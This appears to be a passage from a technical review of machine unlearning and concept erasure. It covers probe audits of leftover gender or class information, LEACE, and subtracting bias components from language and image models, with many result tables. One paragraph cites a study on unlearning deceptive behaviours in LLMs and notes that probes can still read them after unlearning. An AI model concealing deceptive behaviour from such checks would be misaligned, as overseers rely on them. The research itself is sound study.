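Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, found this pattern in image classifiers that had supposedly forgotten a whole class of pictures. They compared each model's own answers with those of a new linear probe trained on its features. These are the accuracies, in per cent, on one forgotten class out of the ten in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs:

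| Model | Own head | New linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Retrained without the class | 0.0 | 77.4 |
| Trained on random labels for the class | 0.0 | 92.5 |
| The same, changing only the most relevant weights | 0.0 | 92.6 |
| Gradient ascent on the class | 0.0 | 67.1 |

With random labels, the model's own head never recognised the class, but the features had barely changed. Gao and colleagues got comparable results from the models' own heads by training only the head, which leaves the features unchanged.

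Gradient ascent is the method in the table most similar to negation, and it lowered the probe's accuracy the most, so subtraction might also reduce leakage somewhat. However, the probe's accuracy after gradient ascent was still 67%, far above the 10% expected from guessing. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger dataset, gradient ascent lowered the probe's accuracy on one forgotten class only from 60.8% to 58.0%.

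The retrained model complicates the comparison because its features still separated the class from the others fairly well, even though it had never been trained on that class. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports 45.1% for a similar test of a retrained model, so the reference value depends heavily on the set-up. There is no retrained model to compare with for gender.

Sign reversal also occurs in large models. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) compared language models' internal features for two contrasting versions of each test prompt. In one late layer of the model QwQ, the average position of one version's features along the direction that originally separated the two versions went from +176 before unlearning to −171 after. A new probe could still tell the versions apart with 93% to 99% accuracy across the layers tested in two models, compared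 with 99% before unlearning.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give a theoretical account of the gap between outputs and features. Suppose that moving the features along some direction v changes all of a model's output scores by almost the same amount. The last step of a language model turns scores into probabilities and ignores any amount common to all of them, so the movement is nearly invisible in the output. Let ε measure how far the changes are from equal, and let μ be the average position along v for each value of the sensitive information. Under their assumptions, which include Gaussian noise with variance τ² along v,

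information visible in the output ≤ ε² · Var(μ)

information present in the features ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

where N(μ), the entropy power, measures how widely μ is spread. The value of ε depends on the output layer, and the second bound depends only on the layers before it. An edit can therefore bring the first quantity to zero and leave the second as large as before.

The second formula is not useful for an attribute with only two values, because N(μ) is then zero. The same reasoning still applies, so if the averages for men and women are far apart along v compared with the noise, a new head that uses v can distinguish men from women.

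### How to run a probe audit

A useful audit of the edited face model would go as follows:

1. Freeze the edited model and record the features that the task head will receive.
2. Gather photographs of people who were not used to train the gender component. Divide them by person into sets for training, tuning and testing the probes.
3. Train a linear probe and several kinds of nonlinear probe to predict gender.
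4. Report balanced accuracy or AUC on the test set, next to chance and to the same probes' results on the unedited model.
5. Repeat the test with random weight changes of the same size in place of the gender component.
6. Repeat it separately within each task label, for example among the over-40s alone.
7. Fine-tune for the real task, then repeat all of these measurements with newly trained probes.

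Dividing the data by person matters because CelebA has about 20 photographs of each of its 10,177 people. If the same person appears in the training and test sets, a probe can score well by recognising individuals.

Nonlinear probes are essential because they can detect an attribute that linear probes miss. *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) tested INLP, which repeatedly finds the direction a linear classifier uses for gender and deletes it. Afterwards, a linear classifier could read gender from a set of word vectors with only 55% accuracy, but a nonlinear one reached 94%. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* found something similar in chest X-ray features, where linear probes were near chance and nonlinear probes reached an AUC of 0.83 to 0.91.

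One nonlinear probe may not be enough either. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested its own erased features with three kinds of probe. On one set of tweets, always guessing the more common group would be right 50.1% of the time. A neural network, the only kind of probe that many audits use, scored 52.9% on that set, while the other two scored 56.0% and 57.3%.

Plain accuracy is misleading when the groups differ in size. Women make up about 58% of the faces in CelebA, so a probe that always predicts "woman" is right 58% of the time. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on women and the accuracy on men, which gives this probe 50%. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level regardless of group sizes, and a value well above or below 0.5 indicates leakage.

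A simple summary is the share of the original leakage that remains:

retention = (AUC after the edit − 0.5) / (AUC before the edit − 0.5)

If the AUC falls from 0.98 to 0.93, for example, 90% of the leakage remains.

The random control tests whether a fall in leakage depends on removing gender information specifically. For each adapted matrix, the auditor draws random matrices B and A, scales their product to the size of the subtracted one, and repeats this several times. *TEMPER* (2026), a face-recognition study, shows why such controls matter. At one setting, its full method lowered gender leakage from 96.0% to 51.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But its compression step alone, which reduces the features to 22 dimensions without using gender labels, lowered leakage to 58.4%. Compression also accounted for nearly all of the damage to recognition. On one test of matching photographs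 of the same person, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 24.3% with compression alone and to 26.6% with the full method.

Every leakage figure should be reported with the model's utility, because destroying the model's features also removes the attribute. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, a model with constant output passed the leakage test with a probe AUC of 0.502, but its AUC on the medical task was exactly 0.5.

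The last step needs a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, which can change leakage by itself. For instance, Iskander and colleagues could read gender from biographies with 97.3% accuracy using the features of RoBERTa, a language model, and with 99.0% after fine-tuning it to predict professions. With that comparison in place, an audit could separate most of the possible reasons why subtraction failed on faces. Here are some invented AUCs for three possible outcomes:

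| Unedited model | After subtraction | After subtraction and fine-tuning | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | The component held little of the model's gender information, or the scale was unsuitable |
| 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.95 | Fine-tuning made gender readable again |
| 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.66 | Gender stayed hard to read, so an unchanged fairness gap probably has another cause |

The two-party arrangement is better suited to this audit than to measuring fairness. The officer has the gender labels, the public base model and the subtracted adapter, so the officer can do the first five steps without the developer. For the last step, the developer would send the task adapter, which the arrangement allows. Only the test within task labels requires both gender and task labels for the same people.

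### How much LEACE leaves behind

The most detailed measurements of leakage after removal concern LEACE, a method that edits a model's features rather than its weights. LEACE makes the average features of two groups, such as men and women, equal. It rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, deletes the one direction along which the group averages differ, and reverses the rescaling. This changes the features less than any other linear edit that equalises the averages.

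Equal averages have a precise consequence, known as linear guardedness. If f′ stands for the edited features and g for gender, then

E[f′ | g = man] = E[f′ | g = woman]

holds exactly when no linear classifier can predict gender from f′ with a lower average loss than a constant guess. The guarantee covers only the data used to calculate the edit, and only linear classifiers. Subtracting an adapter comes with no comparable guarantee for any kind of classifier.

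He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, tested LEACE on 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, treating one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the sensitive attribute. They used four general image models and photographs of 8,142 people. The averages over all pairs were as follows, with the range giving the lowest and highest of the four models:

| Probe after LEACE | AUC |
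|---|---|
| Linear, on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.500 |
| Linear, on new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Nonlinear, on new people | 0.863–0.903 |
| Better of the two, within task labels | 0.860–0.900 |

Between 91.5% and 97.3% of the conditional leakage remained. An auditor who ran only a linear probe on the original data would have reported perfect removal, because LEACE guarantees that result regardless of leakage elsewhere.

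Most of the remaining attribute information was encoded nonlinearly. With features from CLIP, a linear probe that was also given the task label scored 0.579 within labels, while the better of the linear and nonlinear probes scored 0.900. The attributes were mostly ordinary ones such as smiling, so these figures reflect how image models store visible traits in general and may differ for gender.

### Why overall removal conflicts with removal within labels

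He and colleagues also prove that using even a perfect linear eraser requires a choice. Suppose half of the men and 30% of the women in a dataset are over 40, as in the earlier invented counts. Take any linear score computed from the features, such as an age score, and let m₁ be its average for people over 40 and m₀ its average for everyone else.

If the features contain no linear information about gender within age groups, m₁ and m₀ are the same for men and women. The overall average is then 0.5m₁ + 0.5m₀ for men and 0.3m₁ + 0.7m₀ for women. The difference is

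β(m₁ − m₀), with β = 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2

Overall linear removal requires this difference to be zero for every linear score. Since β isn't zero, m₁ must equal m₀, so no linear score can differ on average between people over 40 and everyone else. A model can have any two of overall removal, removal within labels and a linear task signal, but not all three.

A small example shows what an eraser does when it insists on overall removal and keeps the task signal. Suppose the age score averages 1 for everyone over 40 and 0 for everyone else, and the eraser closes the gap between men and women by lowering every man's score by 0.2:

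| Average age score | Men, before | Women, before | Men, after | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 40 or under | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Everyone | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Before the edit, the score contained no information about gender beyond what could be inferred from age. After the edit, men and women have the same average score overall, but men score lower than women within each age group, so the edit has created conditional leakage. Older men are now harder to distinguish from younger women, with scores that differ by 0.8, and older women are easier to distinguish from younger men, with scores that differ by 1.2.

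The conflict doesn't depend on how the eraser works. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, 2025) designed an edit that equalises the group averages and exactly preserves the covariance between features and task label, which helps when the existing head is kept. But they prove that a new linear head trained without a weight penalty makes the same predictions after their edit as after LEACE. By the argument above, their edit must also leave the attribute partly predictable by a linear model among examples with the same task label, whenever label and attribute are associated.

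The result also has a nonlinear version. If gender and age are associated, and the features are completely independent of gender but still informative about age, then the features must depend on gender within age groups. An auditor therefore has to decide in advance whether the application needs gender removed overall, which fits demographic parity, or within each label, which fits equal true-positive rates. In the face study, ordinary fine-tuning had a demographic parity difference of 0.20 on age and 0.47 on "attractive", so these attributes are probably associated with gender strongly enough for the choice to matter.

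Across the 85 pairs, most of which were weakly associated, the overall and within-label AUCs after LEACE differed by only about 0.003 on average. The difference mattered much more in a set of 19,237 hospital chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which shows that the patient has been treated. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, and 11% of those without one did, so β was 0.77.

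The diagnosis alone predicts the tube fairly well. The highest AUC possible from the task label is 0.5 + |β|/2, or 0.886 for these X-rays (and 0.60 for the invented faces). After LEACE, the features still revealed more about the tube than the diagnosis does. Among X-rays with the same diagnosis, an attack on the features had an AUC of 0.771, down from 0.870 before the edit. An auditor could easily miss this by looking only at the attack's overall AUC, which was 0.804 and therefore below the 0.886 possible from the diagnosis alone.

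He et al. calculate this conditional AUC by averaging over the task labels, weighting each label by the number of pairs of people with that label in which one person comes from each group.

With the invented faces, the over-40s contain 50 × 30 = 1,500 such pairs and the rest contain 50 × 70 = 3,500, which gives weights of 0.3 and 0.7. An AUC of 0.9 among the over-40s and 0.7 among the rest would give a weighted average of 0.76, so the AUC for each label is worth reporting as well.

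He and colleagues propose an alternative to LEACE that equalises the groups' averages within each diagnosis and leaves the overall difference alone. It gave almost the same conditional AUC as LEACE, 0.767, but lowered a linear classifier's AUC for collapsed lungs much less, from 0.907 on the original features to 0.865, compared with 0.731 after LEACE. The evidence covers only one pair of attributes, and each test set had only 34 X-rays with a tube but no collapsed lung. The alternative also needs both labels for the same patients, which the two-party arrangement doesn't provide.

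Another method in the same test increased leakage. It estimates how the features vary with the attribute and subtracts the estimate from each patient's features, much as the example above lowers every man's score. A nonlinear attack within diagnoses then had an AUC 0.066 to 0.142 higher than on the untouched features. Adapter subtraction differs in applying the same weight change to everyone, but this result is a good reason to test for increases in leakage as well as decreases.

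### Methods that train against a probe

Some methods do reduce nonlinear leakage considerably. *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks* (Hauzenberger, Masoudian et al., 2022) describes the one most similar in form to subtraction. The method stores a debiasing edit as a separate set of weight changes, at most 1% of the size of the language model BERT-Base, and adds it to the model when needed.

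They train these changes directly for removal. One part of the loss preserves task performance, and another uses a gradient reversal layer to make the attribute harder for an adversary to predict. To measure leakage, they freeze the result, train five new two-layer probes, and report the best one's balanced accuracy. The figures below are in per cent:

| Texts and attribute | Guessing | Ordinary fine-tuning | Edit trained afterwards | Edit trained alongside the task |
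|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender | 50 | 67.2 | 61.6 | 53.7 |
| Tweets, dialect | 50 | 93.0 | 66.0 | 75.4 |
| Tweets, author's gender | 50 | 70.4 | 57.0 | 53.0 |
| Tweets, author's age group | 20 | 53.6 | 31.7 | 30.1 |

Task accuracy stayed within a percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning. A small, stored weight change can evidently remove much of the attribute information a probe can read, so if subtraction fails, it is probably because of how the component is trained. The comparison slightly favors the subnetworks, because the probes have the same two-layer design as the adversaries that the edits were trained to defeat. The method also needs task and attribute labels for the same texts, and the model is not fine-tuned again after the edit.

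The method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* comes closer to removing the attribute completely. On biographies, three additional probes predicted gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the larger group. Classifiers could still predict the person's profession from the same features with 73% to 75% accuracy. So an edit does not always leave the attribute readable, at least for text and the probes tested.

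### Whether readable means used

A model's features can contain gender without its predictions depending on it. For a linear task head with weights w, the average difference in score between men and women who share the task label y is

w · d_y

where d_y is the difference between their average features. A probe can exploit any part of d_y, but the head's average scores differ only if w has some overlap with it. If d_y is large only in dimensions to which the head gives no weight, gender is easy to read and has no effect on the average scores.

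Iskander and colleagues measured both leakage and fairness in classifiers that predict professions from biographies. Their own method, IGBP, trains a neural probe for gender, moves each set of features to the point where the probe is undecided, and repeats this with new probes. RLACE is a linear method. The results for features from BERT without fine-tuning, in per cent or percentage points, were:

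| Method | Accuracy on professions | True-positive-rate gap | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 | 15.6 | 99.3 |
| INLP | 75.7 | 13.5 | 95.8 |
| RLACE | 79.8 | 13.5 | 98.6 |
| IGBP | 78.8 | 9.9 | 69.7 |

RLACE narrowed the gap by two points and barely changed the leakage. IGBP reduced both, and narrowed the gap much more. So hiding gender from nonlinear probes may well help, but leakage is a poor guide to the size of the benefit. (Leakage without any edit is much higher here than the 67% that Hauzenberger and colleagues found in biographies, probably because they removed names and pronouns.)

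In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained chest X-ray classifiers on frozen features from medical and general image models. They compared how readable patients' sex, race and age were, how often the classifier called sick patients healthy, and how easily an attacker could tell who was in its training data.

Sex could be read almost perfectly from RAD-DINO, a medical model, but the underdiagnosis gap between the sexes was close to zero. Age was less readable and had larger gaps. LEACE narrowed the gap between patients under 40 and the largest age group from 0.167 to 0.054 with features from BiomedCLIP, another medical model, and from 0.136 to 0.101 with RAD-DINO features. For patients aged 80 and over, the BiomedCLIP gap changed sign, from −0.027 to 0.035.

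A nonlinear probe's AUC for age fell from 0.820 to 0.561 in BiomedCLIP and from 0.853 to 0.692 in RAD-DINO. More readable age information therefore remained in RAD-DINO, where the gaps also improved less. This is evidence that readable age information contributed to the gaps. But Askari and Golnari removed sex, race and age together, so the improvement may not be due to age alone. They also ran only three random seeds, and a second X-ray collection had a different pattern of gaps.

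In all 72 tests on the main collection, how readable a patient's attributes were had almost no association with how exposed that patient was to membership inference. LEACE didn't reduce this exposure either. With a neural-network head on RAD-DINO, the attack's AUC was 0.907 before removal and 0.913 after. Training that head for 5 passes over the data instead of 30 lowered the attack's AUC to 0.694, with no loss of diagnostic performance. After LEACE, a nonlinear probe could still read sex with an AUC of 0.994, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect from more complete removal.

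Privacy covers more than membership. If a hospital shares features instead of X-rays, anyone who can detect a chest tube from those features learns about the patient's treatment, which is a harm regardless of what the diagnostic classifier does. Being able to read the attribute from the features matters less when the recipient also has the original image. In the face study, the developer has the photograph and can look at the face or run another gender classifier.

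A readable attribute is also arguably a risk before any harm occurs. Developers reuse features for tasks that the audit didn't cover, and a new head trained on biased labels can learn to use gender. An attribute that no probe can find is safer in this respect than one that the current head ignores. However, removing the attribute reduces performance on the task, and some fairness methods need group information to even out their predictions. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* also found small fairness gaps when classifying atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, even though demographics were highly readable.

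An auditor can test more directly whether a model uses the attribute by measuring how well its task score predicts the attribute. On the original X-ray features, a linear classifier's score for collapsed lungs predicted the chest tube with an AUC of 0.909. A score based only on the true diagnosis could reach at most 0.886, so this score also contained information about the tube itself, which He and colleagues regard as a likely shortcut. After LEACE the AUC was 0.569, but the classifier then detected collapsed lungs less reliably in patients with a tube than in those without. For the invented faces, the limit set by true age is 0.60. If a model's age scores ranked men above women with a higher AUC, they would contain gender information beyond true age, although a lower AUC would not prove that they contained none.

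## Results when biased behaviour is subtracted

Most of the encouraging results for negation come from experiments that subtract a bias component learned from stereotyped or otherwise biased material. The researchers tested only whether the model behaved differently afterwards. None of them trained a probe to check whether it still contained information about gender, race or religion.

This work repeatedly uses two datasets, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. StereoSet gives each context a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and a meaningless completion. CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ in only a few words, with one sentence more stereotyped than the other. For both, the bias score is the share of cases in which the model gives the stereotyped version a higher probability than its counterpart. A score of 50% means no overall preference.

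### Stereotypes and hostile comments in LLaMA-2

Dige, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning*, used two families of text generators from Meta, LLaMA-2 and the older OPT. They trained a LoRA adapter for each model on 14,872 biased sentences, subtracted it as Zhang and colleagues had done for toxicity, and tried λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

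Only 4,229 of the sentences were stereotypes from StereoSet, and 497 of those concerned gender. The other 10,643 were online comments that attacked people's identity or were sexually explicit, all with toxicity scores above 0.5. The component therefore came mostly from toxic comments, which makes the experiment closer to the earlier work on toxicity than the paper's title suggests.

With λ = 0.6, the bias score on CrowS-Pairs fell in all four models. The table gives each figure before and after subtraction. The last two columns show percentage accuracy on a group of commonsense tests and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions.

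| Model | Bias score | Perplexity | Commonsense | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 0.656 → 0.604 | 16.42 → 16.78 | 46.06 → 45.13 | 16.66 → 15.99 |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.670 → 0.606 | 14.32 → 14.64 | 48.89 → 47.60 | 23.72 → 23.08 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.681 → 0.636 | 12.29 → 12.58 | 52.62 → 51.15 | 34.43 → 32.58 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.667 → 0.588 | 8.79 → 8.89 | 59.23 → 57.05 | 61.96 → 61.76 |

Dige and colleagues report an 11.8% reduction for LLaMA-2, calculated relative to the whole score. Since 0.5 means no preference, the excess over 0.5 is more informative. It fell from 0.167 to 0.088, or by nearly half.

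A larger scale (λ) reduced the bias score further but harmed the model's performance more. At λ = 1, LLaMA-2's commonsense accuracy was 52.36% and its TriviaQA score 57.31%. Its response to a prompt about Sikhs went off topic and became incoherent. The researchers seem to have chosen λ = 0.6 using the same test scores they report, which could make the results look slightly better than they are. The bias score fell steadily as λ increased, though, so the choice probably didn't matter much.

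Partitioned contrastive gradient unlearning updates only the weights that respond most differently to a stereotyped and a non-stereotyped answer. On LLaMA-2, it left more bias (0.613) than subtraction and did much more damage to the model, with perplexity at 10.80 and TriviaQA accuracy at 49.01%.

### Comparison with preference training

The published version, *Can Machine Unlearning Reduce Social Bias in Language Models?* (2024), uses a different bias measure and adds a stronger competing method, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. Here the model learned to prefer anti-stereotyped continuations from StereoSet to stereotyped ones.

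The new measure comes from RedditBias, a dataset with matched groups of sentences about contrasting targets, such as two religions. Dige and colleagues calculated the model's perplexity on each sentence and report a t-value, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by its standard error. A larger t-value is stronger evidence that the model treats the groups differently. These are the results for LLaMA-2 7B, again with λ = 0.6:

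| Method | t-value | Perplexity | Commonsense | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.17 | 8.79 | 59.23 | 61.96 |
| Subtraction, about 14,000 sentences | 5.34 | 9.47 | 51.05 | 55.83 |
| Subtraction, about 2,000 sentences | 6.01 | 9.24 | 54.53 | 58.37 |
| Preference training | 5.17 | 8.88 | 56.91 | 60.90 |
| Partitioned gradient unlearning | 1.14 | 10.49 | 58.37 | 48.98 |

Subtraction lowered the t-value by 25.5% and preference training by 27.9%. On this model, preference training did better on all four measures, although the abstract calls the two methods comparable. Preference training also used far less data, about 2,000 examples. When the researchers built the bias component from the same examples, subtraction lowered the t-value by only 16%. One advantage of subtraction is that it needs only the stereotyped half of each pair.

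The comparison is less one-sided on OPT. Subtraction did better than preference training on OPT 2.7B, lowering the t-value from 3.44 to 2.05, while preference training lowered it to 2.32. On the other two OPT models, subtraction lowered the t-value by only about 3%. On OPT 6.7B, for example, it went from 3.18 to 3.09 with subtraction and to 1.82 with preference training. However, preference training reduced OPT's fluency more, raising perplexity by 12% to 16%, compared with 3% to 8% for subtraction.

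A t-value is a rather awkward measure of bias because an edit that makes perplexity vary more from sentence to sentence will lower it, even if the average gap between the groups stays the same. Partitioned gradient unlearning had by far the lowest t-value on LLaMA-2, but the edited model produced text that broke down into repeated letters.

Subtraction also lowered commonsense accuracy much more in the published version of the study than in the preprint, by about eight points compared with two for the same model and λ. Longer training is a likely reason. In the preprint, the LLaMA-2 adapter trained for 1,500 steps of 16 sentences, about 1.6 passes over the data. In the published version, training ran for ten passes, and the researchers kept the adapter with the lowest loss. Longer training usually changes the weights more, so subtracting 0.6 times the component was probably a larger edit.

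### The Bias Vector method

In *Bias Vector*, Shirafuji, Takenaka and Taguchi (2024) applied negation to BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, three older language models that learn by filling in hidden words. Developers mostly use such models as a starting point for classifiers, much as the face study uses ViT-Base, so this language experiment is the closest to the face study in purpose.

The researchers filled the blanks in StereoSet's sentences with the stereotyped word, as in "The mother takes care of the children at home." They trained each model on these sentences for 30 passes, hiding 15% of the tokens for it to predict, and then subtracted the resulting change in all weights except those of the normalisation layers. The paper reports 8,498 sentences in total, but its counts for race, profession, gender and religion add up to 8,858. All results are averages over ten random seeds.

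To measure bias they used the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which looks at a model's internal features instead of its answers. Suppose that A is a set of sentences about women, B a set about men, X a set about science and Y a set about the arts. For each sentence w in X or Y, the test calculates

s(w) = average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b)

where cos is the cosine similarity between the features of two sentences, a runs over A and b over B. The effect size is the average of s over X minus its average over Y, divided by a standard deviation. It is zero if science and the arts are equally close to both genders.

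For utility they used GLUE, a group of language-understanding tasks, fine-tuning the edited model on each task. The SEAT figures below are average absolute effect sizes for gender, race and religion, so lower is better. The GLUE figures are plain averages of the ten scores reported for each model. (The paper's own averages seem to weight the scores differently in different rows, which exaggerates the loss at λ = 10.)

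| λ | BERT, SEAT | BERT, GLUE | ALBERT, SEAT | ALBERT, GLUE | RoBERTa, SEAT | RoBERTa, GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.672 | 0.753 | 0.675 | 0.754 | 0.733 | 0.779 |
| 1 | 0.447 | 0.757 | 0.534 | 0.768 | 0.570 | 0.778 |
| 10 | 0.446 | 0.678 | 0.311 | 0.473 | 0.272 | 0.738 |
| 100 | 0.202 | 0.367 | 0.201 | 0.373 | 0.411 | 0.370 |

At λ = 1, the effect size fell by 0.177 on average and GLUE scores hardly changed. At λ = 100, the models were useless. On a test of whether film reviews are positive, for example, all three scored 51%, about the same as guessing. Their low SEAT scores at that scale mean little, as Shirafuji and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that can no longer tell sentences apart has no associations to measure. The researchers had expected large scales to reverse the bias, and on individual tests for gender and race it did reverse before the effect sizes shrank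 to zero. This reversal is better evidence than the low scores at λ = 100 that the component captured a real direction of bias.

RoBERTa lost surprisingly little performance at λ = 10. Its entire loss on GLUE came from the task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, where its score fell from 0.552 to zero, which usually means that a model gives every sentence the same answer. The training settings may explain why RoBERTa tolerated such a large λ. With batches of 128, 30 passes through the data take only about 2,000 steps, but the researchers set the learning rate to rise over the first 10,000. The rate would have reached only about a fifth of its intended value, so the subtracted component was probably small, and a λ of 10 here isn't comparable with a λ of 10 elsewhere.

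Components for a single attribute were much less effective than the combined component. With only the gender sentences, the average effect size at λ = 1 fell from 0.672 to 0.653 in BERT and from 0.733 to 0.672 in RoBERTa, but rose from 0.675 to 0.736 in ALBERT. This is partly expected, because the average also includes tests for race and religion, and there were fewer than a thousand gender sentences. Still, the results for the combined component give little reason to expect that the method will reduce one particular bias.

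The larger gap in the evidence is that Shirafuji and colleagues measured bias with SEAT only before fine-tuning, but measured performance with GLUE after it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the finished classifiers were any fairer. Steed and colleagues' results for RoBERTa give some reason to doubt that they were, because a different debiasing method had almost no effect on the classifiers trained afterwards.

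### Ethos and partial subtraction

Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Ethos*, try to subtract only the harmful part of a bias component, without unrelated features such as sentence style. Their method uses singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σ sₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

The uₖ are perpendicular to each other and have length one, as do the vₖ, and the singular value sₖ gives the size of each piece. To reduce bias in GPT-2, the method goes as follows:

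1. Fine-tune the original model on the less stereotyped sentence from each pair in CrowS-Pairs. Call the weight change Δθ_aux.
2. Add Δθ_aux to the original model and decompose each of the resulting weight matrices. Collect the uₖ as the columns of U and the vₖ as the columns of V.
3. Fine-tune the original model separately on the more stereotyped sentences. This gives the bias component, with a change ΔW for each matrix.
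4. Express each change in the new coordinates, as S = UᵀΔW V.
5. Set every entry of S to zero if its absolute value is less than 3% of the largest. Call the result S̃.
6. Convert back with ΔW̃ = U S̃ Vᵀ, and build the final model as θ0 + Δθ_aux − λΔθ̃, where Δθ̃ contains all the filtered changes.

For example, if S had the entries 0.50, 0.01, −0.20 and 0.004, the threshold would be 0.015, and the method would keep only 0.50 and −0.20.

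The researchers reason that the model already has plenty of general knowledge, so training on biased text should change the directions for that knowledge only slightly. Large changes should then mark what is new, which they take to be the bias. This is a conjecture, because although the decomposition makes directions perpendicular, nothing guarantees that each one corresponds to a separate idea, or that sentence style produces only small changes.

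They tested the result on StereoSet, using λ = 2. Besides the bias score, StereoSet has a language score, the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful completion to a meaningless one. For GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, the scores were as follows, with bias first and language second:

| Method | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.70, 92.79 | 62.65, 93.01 | 65.11, 93.83 |
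| Ordinary negation | 62.74, 89.22 | 59.16, 89.80 | 61.92, 93.37 |
| Ethos without the filter | 62.96, 89.42 | 59.00, 89.90 | 61.56, 93.75 |
| Ethos | 62.62, 90.86 | 60.47, 90.61 | 60.95, 93.80 |

Ordinary negation produced most of the reduction in bias. The filter mainly preserved some language ability, and it also left more racial bias in place. Gender bias remained substantial with every method, since the model still preferred the stereotyped version in more than 62% of cases.

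On the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, Ethos barely changed the gender bias score, which went from 62.65 to 62.64, while the language score fell from 92.01 to 89.40. INLP, the method that deletes linear gender directions from a model's features, did better, with a bias score of 60.17 and a language score of 91.62. Ethos had better bias scores than INLP on race (55.59 against 58.96) and religion (58.54 against 63.95), although its language score for race was about four points lower.

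Gao, Niu and colleagues also tested the method on toxicity, and those results help to separate the effect of the filter from that of the added Δθ_aux. On OPT 1.3B, ordinary negation raised perplexity from 12.5 to 16.6. Ethos kept it at 12.6 with the filter and 12.7 without it. With the filter but without Δθ_aux, perplexity was again 16.6. In this test, at least, adding the effect of training on harmless text protected fluency, and the filter contributed very little.

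### Stereotyped captions in CLIP

Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (*Freeze and Reveal*, 2025) applied a similar edit to CLIP, which has separate parts for images and text. They used CelebA-Dialog, a set of celebrity faces with written captions. They labelled each person male or female from the caption's pronouns, and used ratings for features such as beards, smiles and eyeglasses to label examples as stereotypical or not. They then fine-tuned the text part, the image part or both on the stereotypical pairs, and subtracted the resulting change in weights.

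Their formula has two settings where others have one:

W_new = W0 − (1 − blend) · α · ΔW

With the reported values, α = 0.56 and blend = 0.78, the effective λ is (1 − 0.78) × 0.56, or about 0.12. The main results in the other studies come from much larger scales, from 0.5 to 2.

The study tested CLIP on VisoGender, which uses photographs of people at work. CLIP has to match the person to the right gender, first in pictures of one person and then in harder pictures of two. Utility is the average of the accuracies for men and women, and bias is the gap between them. The table also includes the study's two other methods. One fine-tunes CLIP on examples that go against the stereotypes, and the other on about a third of the data, chosen with a stereotype score.

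| Method and part trained | Accuracy, one person | Gap, one person | Accuracy, two people | Gap, two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Subtraction, text | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Subtraction, image | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Subtraction, both | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Counter-stereotyped examples, both | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Selected examples, both | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.34 |

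Subtraction severely reduced the model's accuracy and widened the gap for pictures of one person. The gap of 0.08 in the harder test is not evidence of success, because the model was wrong about nearly everyone. Ordinary fine-tuning on counter-stereotyped examples closed the gap for pictures of one person and slightly improved accuracy.

The result may be due more to this particular experiment than to subtraction itself. Kavuri and colleagues chose α and blend with a random search that rewarded accuracy and penalised the gap. A blend of 1 leaves CLIP unchanged, with an accuracy of 0.94 and a gap of 0.06 for one person, both better than any of the subtraction results. A search that worked properly on similar data should have found a blend close to 1, so either the search used very different data or something went wrong.

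The captions contain pronouns, so fine-tuning on them teaches CLIP to match "he" with men's faces and "she" with women's. VisoGender tests this same skill, so subtracting the fine-tuned weights is likely to weaken it. The researchers meant to build a bias component, but the component they subtracted was probably in large part an attribute component. If CLIP has only two genders to choose from, an accuracy of 0.17 means that it mostly gave the opposite answer, so it could still distinguish pictures of men from pictures of women. Ilharco and colleagues' edited CLIP showed the same pattern on handwritten digits.

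### Tabular data

A poster from Purdue University, *Unlearning Machine Learning Bias using Task Vector Arithmetic* (Pote and Pradhan, 2025), is the only one of these studies to measure the fairness of decisions about people. It uses TabNet, a neural network for tables of data, and two datasets. COMPAS has 7,214 records of criminal defendants and is used to predict whether they will reoffend, while Adult has 45,221 records and is used to predict income.

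Pote and Pradhan trained TabNet on the real task, then fine-tuned it on a subset of highly biased records and subtracted the resulting change in weights with λ = 0.5. They measured how much groups differed in the rate of favourable predictions, the true-positive rate, the false-positive rate and precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct). They report that fairness improved on both datasets and that accuracy fell by 2% to 3%.

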